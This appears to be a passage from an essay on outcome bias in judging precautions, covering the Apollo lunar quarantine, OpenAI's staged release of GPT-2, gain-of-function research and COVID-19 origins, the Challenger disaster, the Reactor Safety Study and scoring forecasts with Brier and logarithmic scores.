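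By the exact form of the rule of three, three harmless landings can rule out only risks above 63% per landing. The officials had far better evidence, because scientists had examined the rocks and found them sterile. This direct study of the hazard, as with Rowe and Martin's mice, made it reasonable to end the quarantine.

Hackaday's *The Fake Moon Landing Quarantine* (2023) compares calling the lunar quarantine a success to paying for a service that keeps elephants from falling down the chimney. The comparison is a fair criticism of the claim that the quarantine protected the Earth, since there was nothing to protect it from. But it doesn't show that taking precautions in 1969 was a mistake, because nobody had yet studied a Moon rock.

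In a 2023 study in the journal *Isis*, based on archival research, Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, concluded that the lunar quarantine would probably have failed. He argues that if the Moon had harboured the microbes that seemed most likely, they would have infected the astronauts, escaped into the Pacific and got out of the Houston laboratory. One flaw he describes, according to IFLScience, is that the capsule vented itself as it came down. Degroot concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed".

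According to History News Network's *Science Historian*, he also found that NASA officials knew lunar germs could be an existential threat, though an unlikely one, and that the quarantine probably would not keep the Earth safe. Hackaday summarises his finding that most of the money and engineering went towards protecting the astronauts and the mission. The National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) had already concluded that the quarantine "would have to be judged a failure", because it made work on the samples much harder and would not have protected the Earth from lethal organisms.

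An invented example shows how much the leaks matter. Suppose that a lunar plague had a 1 in a million chance of happening and would have killed all 3.6 billion people then alive, for an expected loss of 3,600 lives. A quarantine with a 90% chance of stopping it would have saved 3,240 lives on average, which would justify a great deal of inconvenience. A quarantine with a 1% chance would have saved 36. The danger would be the same in both cases, so judging a quarantine only by whether the Moon had germs misses the difference between a good precaution and a poor one.

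The leaks also affect how we should judge the landing. If officials expected the quarantine to fail, then by sending astronauts they exposed everyone on Earth to nearly the full risk, however small, while the public saw a precaution that seemed to deal with it. Because the Moon turned out to be sterile, people who remember Apollo 11 as a triumph and the quarantine as a fuss think the landing was safer than anyone could have known and the effort to contain the danger sillier than it was.

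### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a program that continued a passage of text by predicting the next word. It could produce a page of fairly coherent prose, though it sometimes needed several tries. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. OpenAI released only a much smaller version.

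OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model. The post listed four such applications: misleading news articles, online impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing. It called the decision an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the problem.

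Critics and supporters argued before anyone knew the result, so their views are useful as judgments made at the time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which computer security experts use when they report a flaw privately so that the software's maker can repair it. The EFF pointed out that there was no equivalent maker to fix fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for a full release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model but left open whether OpenAI should have done so. The online magazine The Gradient published one essay asking OpenAI to open-source the model and another defending the decision on the grounds that developers should consider how people might misuse their work.

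### Nine months of staged release

In May OpenAI turned its partial release into a staged one, publishing larger versions in turn and sharing the largest privately with research partners.

| 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It feared misuse of the larger versions. |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of this size. |
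| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told it that they had replicated GPT-2. |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". |

The delay produced some findings. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories written by GPT-2, after a person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. In one group, 72% found the stories credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. On a ten-point scale of credibility, text from the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small difference between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model. This was better reasoning than assuming that the largest version was safe because the smaller ones had done no harm.

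An extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could learn to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text but thought it too weak to use alone. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 1 article in 100 and the detector correctly classified 95% of GPT-2's articles and 95% of those written by people. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 by GPT-2 and 495 by people, so about five in six flagged articles would be the work of people.

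Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported on OpenAI's monitoring of public forums for misuse of GPT-2. They found people discussing how to misuse the model, but most had little technical skill and had probably heard of it in the news, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They found nobody writing code to misuse it. But they warned that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with such models. OpenAI's statement that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse was therefore accurate, but its search could have missed the most capable users.

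OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, and the feared flood of fake news did not come in the months that followed. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that this was partly because other models were already available, in which case withholding GPT-2 could not have prevented much. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), two master's students at Brown University had published their own version before the full release to show that holding the model back was futile. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

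The delay also had drawbacks. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) mentions a doctor at Imperial College London who needed only 24 hours to adapt GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts, and who could have done it sooner if OpenAI had released the model at once. The delay also made it harder for independent researchers to study the model. Both the drawbacks and the protection were modest. In February 2019 nobody knew how people would use such a program, so the decision was defensible as a short experiment, though the evidence would have been a poor basis for a permanent ban.

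### "Too dangerous to release"

The day after OpenAI published its post on GPT-2, the *Independent* ran a story by Cockburn (2019) under the headline "AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators", although OpenAI had not said this in its post. Within days, researchers were joking that they had made their own breakthroughs that were too dangerous to share, according to a news article reposted on The Lowdown Blog (2019). Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and stirring up "mass hysteria".

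People remember the headline better than the post. The headline turned an expression of doubt into a confident prediction of disaster, which is much easier to mock when no disaster comes. Someone who knows only the headline will conclude that OpenAI was badly wrong, though the post listed possible misuses without claiming how likely they were.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The decision invited comparison with GPT-2 because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's research director in 2019 and a co-author of the GPT-2 post. *Mythical monster* (2026) noted that OpenAI had "initially declared it too dangerous to be released" and that far more powerful models had since appeared "without unleashing Armageddon", but also suggested that Amodei might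 be right this time. On 8 April surprisetalk (2026) reposted a 2019 *Slate* article about GPT-2 on a forum for programmers, and one reply listed the episode among OpenAI's "classic" moments of hype.

A company's record of warnings is legitimate evidence about its next one, but a single false alarm is weak evidence. GPT-2 is therefore only a weak reason to conclude that AI companies raise alarms to attract attention and to discount the next alarm, though the reason is stronger when some of the same people raise it. Suppose that a careful company's warnings would prove right 1 time in 5, that a publicity-seeking company's would prove right 1 time in 50, and that each kind of company is equally likely. After one warning that comes to nothing, the chance that the company is seeking publicity rises from 50% to 55%. A long series of false alarms would raise it much more.

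On the other reading, GPT-2 was an early rehearsal with little downside, and its harmlessness is almost no evidence about a model with different abilities. Anthropic had specific evidence about Mythos Preview. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the company's previous model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create a buzz, but that he expected the caution to be warranted in this case.

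In June 2026, a commenter in a discussion that AbuAssar (2026) had started offered another reading, arguing that caution had been fair in 2019, when nobody knew what good text generation would do, but that the warning about Mythos was a marketing gimmick. The commenter at least judged each warning by what people knew at the time. The GPT-2 case cannot show whether Anthropic was right to wait until June to make models of this class generally available.

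Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, thought that harms forecast from a good understanding of a technology will happen at some point, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, how widely and how badly (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He was also wary of using imagined risks to justify new government powers, because governments seldom give powers back. By 2024, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 from scratch for about $20.

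### Comparing the three

| | Recombinant DNA | Lunar quarantine | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A seven-month pause, then years of restrictions on some experiments | A special laboratory, slower work on samples and weeks of isolation for each crew | Nine months without the full model |
| Could people undo it? | They could end the pause, but could not recall an organism that had spread | They could stop after any mission, but could not recall a lunar germ | OpenAI could release the model later, but could not take it back |
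| Written grounds | A published letter that named the experiments and admitted the lack of data | Documents that called the danger unlikely but existential | A public post that listed misuses and admitted doubt |
| What the delay taught | The usual laboratory bacteria were much safer than people had feared | The rocks held no life | How convincing the text was and how hard it was to detect |

Ending each of these precautions was much easier than reversing the harm it was meant to prevent, which favours a short delay when the danger is poorly understood. The advantage shrinks if the delay cannot be maintained. In 2022 Stability AI offered controlled access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing it, and somebody leaked the model 12 days later (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). The advantage disappears if a temporary rule becomes permanent, as Clark feared.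 The NIH avoided this by loosening its rules as evidence came in.

The three precautions differed more in the strength of their written justifications than in the burdens they imposed. Berg and his colleagues named the experiments that worried them, so other scientists could test whether those experiments were dangerous. The four misuses OpenAI listed were vaguer, and its post did not say what level of harm would have stopped the next release. NASA's doubts about its own quarantine became widely known only after a historian searched the archives more than fifty years later. People in 1969 could not fairly have judged the quarantine, because they did not know what the officials knew.

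In all three cases, studying the hazard was more useful than waiting. But NASA learned nothing from the harmless missions about whether its containment worked, because sterile rocks could not reveal a leak. Engineers could have tested the containment by putting a harmless, easily recognised microbe on the returning equipment and looking for it outside the laboratory. The quarantine might then have failed publicly when the consequences were still small.

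## Judging a risk when the outcome is disputed: gain-of-function research and COVID-19

NASA's scientists could examine Moon rocks and learn that the danger they had guarded against did not exist, but nobody has settled where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from. It may have reached people from an animal, or it may have escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known cases appeared. Many people judge gain-of-function research, which scientists had been arguing about since 2011, by which of these explanations they believe.

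Gain-of-function research alters a germ so that it gains or strengthens some ability, such as spreading easily, causing severe disease or infecting a new species. Researchers do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. Much of it is harmless, and the dispute is over the small part that could produce a germ deadly and contagious enough to cause a pandemic.

### The dispute before 2020

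H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, submitted papers on altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier called his "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that would help someone repeat the work. The board reversed its position in 2012, and the journals published both papers in full.

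In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended the pause and ended it after a year.

Then in 2014 the CDC disclosed that its staff had mishandled anthrax, Ebola and H5N1. That October the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It commissioned a risk assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which delivered its final report in 2016. Data on accidents were so poor that the firm mostly estimated how much altering a virus would add to the risk from the natural strain. The advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

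The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework for reviewing proposals to enhance germs that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that the framework left out viruses found in nature, whatever their pandemic potential. By early 2019 reviewers had approved the bird flu work of both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

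### Two estimates of one danger

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the funding pause with a calculation of the pandemic risk. American laboratories handling dangerous germs at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels, had reported four staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In influenza models, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a worldwide outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

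They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The expected loss was then 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. (Their minimum toll for a single pandemic, 2 million, seems to be a slip. Their inputs give about 17 million, which is also what the figure of 2,000 requires.)

Their other source, the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time worker-years. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, this implies a 10% chance of an infection each year, 50 times the first rate. The starting figure was therefore uncertain even before any dispute about safeguards.

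Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied in January 2015 that these calculations ignored his laboratory's precautions. He started with the American reports but counted only viruses, which had caused none of the reported infections, and then lowered the rate for each precaution. He estimated that an infection at his ten-person facility would spread to someone else far less than once in 33 billion years.

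The two estimates, expressed per worker per year, differ by a factor of about two billion. The table breaks down this factor, starting from the NIAID rate.

| Fouchier's step | Cuts the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 worker-years | About 700 times | The total counts everyone with permission to enter, however little they worked there |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times | No data support the number |
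| Vaccinated staff | 3 times | The recorded infection rates already reflect vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | The drugs help only if someone notices the exposure |
| Treated workers give off less virus | 100 times | Probably 5 to 8 times, at best |
| Quarantine | 100 times | It works only if someone notices in time |
| The virus spreads less well in people than pandemic flu | 2 times | The experiments were meant to shed light on spread in people |

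Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) raised the objections in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*. On the first step, they applied the rule of three, by which zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, hardly below the 0.2% they had used. Viral infections had also occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan.

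Fouchier also multiplied his factors as if they were independent, but several of them fail together. On his figures, antiviral drugs and quarantine together cut the risk 500-fold. If staff missed one exposure in ten, the people involved would get neither, and the two measures would cut the risk only about tenfold.

His safeguards would do even less if a virus left the building by mistake. In all three CDC incidents of 2014, staff sent out material they wrongly believed to be harmless or free of the dangerous germ, so the people who received it had no reason to take special care.

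Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited Ord and colleagues' argument that a tiny calculated risk matters less than the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's model was badly mistaken and that the true risk was 0.01% per laboratory per year, the lowest of the 2014 figures. That possibility alone would make the risk 1 in 10 million per year, more than 3,000 times his highest estimate.

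### What a funder could have concluded in 2015

The higher estimate also had weaknesses, including several that Lipsitch and Inglesby listed themselves. Most of this work took place in laboratories with more protection than ordinary level 3, and an altered bird flu might kill fewer than 1% of patients or fail to spread among people. Fouchier added that a decade of such studies had produced no recorded infections. But ten years without an infection at a single laboratory rules out only yearly infection rates above about 26%.

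His argument that the altered viruses had adapted to ferrets, not people, also weakened the case for the research. If ferrets are a poor guide to people, the viruses are less dangerous, but they also reveal less about which natural strains to fear. If only a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous in people, the risk would fall to a quarter, which on the 2014 figures is still at least 500 expected deaths per laboratory per year, and health officials who relied on the findings would chase the wrong strain three times out of four. In *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015) later found that how well different types of flu spread among ferrets explains 66% of the variation in how well they spread among people. Ferrets are therefore a useful but imperfect guide, and neither side could entirely dismiss the risk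 or the benefit.

Klotz (2015) estimated a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that an infection would escape and cause a pandemic, even if all 30 laboratories in the field were as careful as Fouchier's, which he thought highly unlikely. Multiplying that chance by the 140 million deaths he considered possible gives an expected loss of about 4,200 lives.

A funder in 2015 could reach a decision without settling which figure was right. Relying on Fouchier's figure required near certainty that he had accounted for every way a virus could escape the laboratory, and accidents the previous year had shown some that his calculation left out. The benefits also had to be ones that safer research could not provide, a condition that Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) took from the Nuremberg Code in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. On that evidence, the case for resuming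 the riskiest experiments was weak, though it might have been stronger for a laboratory that published its accident records and could show what its experiments added.

### How COVID-19 changed the argument

In April 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 43% of Americans thought the new virus had arisen naturally, while 29% thought someone had made it in a laboratory. By early 2023 about two thirds of Americans told the polling firm YouGov that it definitely or probably came from a laboratory in China. The questions differed, so the polls do not measure the shift exactly. By contrast, 168 experts surveyed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, for a 2024 report gave an average probability of 77% to a natural origin and 21% to a research accident.

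Some scientists changed their minds for reasons other than the outcome. Ian Lipkin, a Columbia University virologist, co-wrote an influential 2020 paper that found a laboratory origin implausible. In 2021 he said his view had changed after he learned that researchers in Wuhan had worked with bat coronaviruses at biosafety level 2, which he considered too lax. That practice would have been just as troubling if no pandemic had followed.

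*Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) called for tighter and more open reviews on 22 January 2020, before the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 had properly begun, so Lipsitch and Inglesby did not need to change their position. The pandemic made their earlier warnings look prophetic to many people, but it did not change how good those warnings were in 2014.

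In April 2025 the White House published a web page, *Lab Leak* (2025), that presented a laboratory escape as the true origin of COVID-19. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". The NIH suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026).

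The permanent rules came in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making a germ more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. A new independent body will review borderline projects. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are both in place.

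The policy sets no numerical risk threshold, so researchers have to judge whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for years, warned that the policy could be too loose or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would hamper the response to future outbreaks.

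A less famous proposal, the draft biosafety policy that the NIH published in August 2026 to replace its old recombinant DNA guidelines, might do more to settle the 2015 dispute. Institutions would have to report every confirmed or possible laboratory infection, and every incident at the two strictest biosafety levels, according to the NIH's table of changes (2026). In 2015, Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for accident figures sorted by biosafety level.

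### What the evidence on the origin shows

Many of the earliest known patients had links to a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. Swabs from its stalls contained genetic material from both the virus and animals that can catch it, such as raccoon dogs. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and investigators took the swabs after the outbreak had begun, so infected people could have left the virus there.

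On the other side, the Wuhan Institute of Virology held a large collection of bat coronaviruses and in 2018 joined an unsuccessful American grant proposal to alter such viruses. The White House also points to researchers who fell ill in autumn 2019, but US intelligence agencies found their symptoms consistent with several diseases. Its page describes one feature of the virus as unknown in nature. The closest known relatives lack that feature, but other coronaviruses have it. Nobody has shown that the institute possessed the virus or a close enough ancestor before the outbreak.

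| Body | Published position | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies, 2023 | Natural exposure more likely | Low |
| FBI, 2023 | Laboratory more likely | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy, 2023 | Laboratory more likely | Low |
| CIA, January 2025 | Research-related origin more likely | Low |
| German foreign intelligence service, 2020 (reported by the press in 2025) | Laboratory more likely | 80% to 95% |
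| World Health Organization's expert group, June 2025 | Available evidence favours animals, but it cannot rule out a laboratory | No figure |
| Chinese government, April 2025 | Laboratory leak "extremely unlikely" | No figure |

American intelligence agencies call a judgment "low confidence" when their information is thin or hard to corroborate, not when they think the judgment is improbable. Two agencies can therefore reach opposite low-confidence conclusions without either having made a mistake. The dispute has also become political. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reported that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of NIAID, of steering the agencies away from the laboratory theory.

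### If the virus came from a laboratory

A proven escape would be strong evidence that such accidents are more common than the optimists believed. Suppose ten laboratories had each done comparable work for ten years. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the chance of a pandemic from this work was between 1% and 10%. If all ten laboratories had been as safe as Fouchier thought his own was, the chance was at most 3 in a billion. The escape would be at least three million times as likely on the first estimate, and hardly anyone could still believe the second applied to laboratories in general.

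Even so, a lab accident in Wuhan would not show that the bird flu experiments were unacceptable. Fouchier had claimed his figure only for a facility with his precautions, and the Wuhan laboratories may have had far fewer. The accident might also not have involved gain-of-function research, since a worker could have caught an unaltered virus from a bat or a sample. The 2017 framework did not cover work with unaltered viruses, so an infection of that kind would be a stronger reason to regulate virus collection than to ban the Rotterdam experiments.

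Whether those experiments were acceptable depends on what scientists could learn from them, what they could have learned from safer studies instead, and what the funders knew about the danger. The best argument against the experiments was in print by 2014. A lab escape would teach little to anyone who accepted its figures then, because they already thought one quite possible. It would give anyone who rejected those figures good reason to raise their estimate of the risk, but someone else's accident alone would not show that Fouchier had been reckless.

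### If the virus came from an animal

If COVID-19 had a natural origin, the same 100 laboratory-years passed without causing this pandemic. That was at least 90% likely even if Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure is right. Someone who had thought that figure and Fouchier's equally likely to be right should lower the probability of Lipsitch and Inglesby's from 50% to about 47%, the same small change as after one safe run of the dangerous machine described earlier.

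Defenders of the research could fairly say that a natural origin for COVID-19 would confirm how dangerous wild viruses are. Fouchier argued in 2015 that the next flu pandemic was far more likely to come from nature, which had produced one about every 30 years, than from a laboratory. The natural danger makes understanding pandemics more valuable, but it doesn't show that creating new strains is the best way to do so, nor does it make the added danger from those strains acceptable.

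A natural origin would not clear the laboratories in Wuhan of carelessness either. If researchers there handled unfamiliar bat viruses with too little protection, as Lipkin came to believe, they were equally careless whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or at a market.

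## Estimates written down before the result

People can still judge the 2015 dispute over bird flu experiments fairly, because Fouchier and his critics published their figures and reasons five years before COVID-19. One proposed remedy for outcome bias is to require a similar record for every large gamble. Before the result is known, the people in charge would write down the estimated risk, who made the estimate, the reasons for it, any dissent and the risk threshold. People judging the gamble later would work from that record.

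| Item | Distortion it guards against |
|---|---|
| The estimate | After a success people remember the danger as smaller than they thought it was, and after a disaster as larger. |
| Its author | People claim or shed responsibility later, and readers cannot see who had a stake in a low figure. |
| The grounds | A lucky guess looks like sound reasoning, or somebody supplies the reasoning afterwards. |
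| The dissent | After a success people forget the critics, and after a disaster they remember only the critics who were right. |
| The risk threshold | People who want to go ahead move the limit until the risk fits under it. |

The record also has to cover projects that went well. After a disaster, somebody nearly always turns out to have warned of it. Only a record of harmless projects can show how often similar warnings were not followed by a disaster.

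### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets had failed. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

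The two groups also had very different reasons for their estimates. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

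Feynman interviewed engineers after the Challenger accident, so hindsight may have raised their risk estimates. Studies done before the accident are better evidence. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, describes a study that NASA needed because a Shuttle was due to launch a spacecraft carrying plutonium. The study found that booster rockets had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had disregarded its own data, apparently at the sponsor's direction. NASA's low figures would therefore have looked unfounded even if Challenger had landed safely.

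Officials also cited the 24 earlier flights, none of which had lost a crew. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". If the risk was 1 in 100, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The run therefore raised the odds of the managers' figure against 1 in 100 by a factor of only 1.3, while the loss of Challenger lowered them by a factor of 1,000.

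Several of the safe flights had also been near misses. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, which the designers never intended. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design has failed.

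NASA also loosened its limits. For the Shuttle's main engines, its original rule was that two sample engines must each have run without failure for twice as long as the time it wanted to approve. It later applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines. For one set of turbine blades, it then set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which a test had already found cracks. Finally, it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, although the aviation authority whose rule it had borrowed counted any crack. Writing the limits down did not stop managers from loosening them, but Feynman could trace these steps because NASA had kept its criteria and a history of the changes.

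Decades later, NASA used a model built on 30 years of flights to calculate the risk of flying the Shuttle as it had been at each stage of the program (Hamlin, 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces the result for the first flight, a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and fell markedly only after accidents had revealed its main causes. If each flight had carried a 1 in 12 risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been only 12%.

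The recalculated figure relies on what NASA learned from losing Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, so it would be unfair to hold the managers to it. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before the Challenger flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk, or roughly 1 in 50. That is still close to the engineers' figure and about 2,000 times the managers'. The engineers were also too optimistic, but their error is much easier to excuse.

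### The reactor study

In 1957, experts polled for the US Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a severe reactor accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975, made a more careful estimate.

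The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) could draw on about 200 reactor-years of American commercial operation without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only risks above about 1.5% per reactor per year, so the researchers used fault trees instead. These trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it and combine the probabilities of those failures. The researchers estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

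Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study. Its published summary gives an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as 1 in 5 billion, and the uncertainty in its accident probabilities as a factor of five either way. According to the summary, "a broader segment of society" should decide what risk is acceptable.

NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes on the agency's web page *The Reactor Safety Study* that officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, and that the study's summary sounded far surer than the data allowed. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary's "soothing tones". In January 1979 the NRC disavowed the summary.

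Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the study's reputation recovered because it had identified small coolant leaks and operators' mistakes as important causes of a meltdown. The accident was a good reason to trust the study's account of the causes, but also a reason to doubt its estimate of 1 in 20,000, which made a meltdown so early unlikely.

By 2014, Benjamin and colleagues had counted three accidents with core melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That rate, 1 in 5,000, was four times the predicted one. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. The observed rate was still within the study's stated uncertainty, which allowed for up to 1 in 4,000. An industry report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor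 Safety*, had argued that the study was, at most, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

The accident count depends on how meltdowns are grouped and which reactor types are included. Benjamin and colleagues count the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident. The American study did not cover Chernobyl's type of reactor.

### Scoring forecasts

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and these numbers. A lower score is better.

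Suppose it rains on four days out of five. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain every day scores 0.04 on each wet day and 0.64 on the dry one, for an average of 0.16. A forecaster who says 100% every day scores 0 on each wet day and 1 on the dry one, for an average of 0.20. One who always says 50% averages 0.25. The first forecaster has the lowest, and so best, score because the stated chance matched how often it rained.

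A single trial in which nothing happens can barely distinguish a forecast of 1 in a million from a forecast of 1 in 1,000. The first gets a Brier score of almost exactly 0, and the second gets 0.000001. It would take about 3,000 such trials in a row to cast serious doubt on the 1 in 1,000 forecast.

The Brier score barely distinguishes a 1% forecast of a rare disaster from a 0.001% forecast, even when the disaster occurs. A logarithmic score separates them better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. The table shows this score for both Shuttle estimates over the first 25 flights.

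| | Engineers (1 in 100) | Managers (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, 24 safe flights | 0.0001 | 0.0000000001 |
| Average Brier score, including Challenger | 0.0393 | 0.0400 |
| Total logarithmic score, 24 safe flights | 0.24 | 0.0002 |
| Total logarithmic score, including Challenger | 4.85 | 11.51 |

The managers scored better on both measures until the disaster, so an organisation that rewarded its forecasters by score would have rewarded complacency for 24 flights.

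Pooling forecasts from many projects makes them easier to check. If an agency makes 1,000 independent forecasts that each give an event a 1 in 1,000 chance, about one of the events should happen. If ten happen, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because chance alone would produce that many only about once in ten million times. But pooling exposes overconfidence more easily than it confirms a tiny risk. If an agency makes 1,000 forecasts of one in a million and none of the events happens, that shows only that the average risk was below about 0.3%.

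Forecasters can also record predictions about smaller things they can check every time, such as how deeply the hot gas will erode a seal on the next flight. Feynman noted that some of the data points behind NASA's erosion formula were twice the value it predicted, and others were half.

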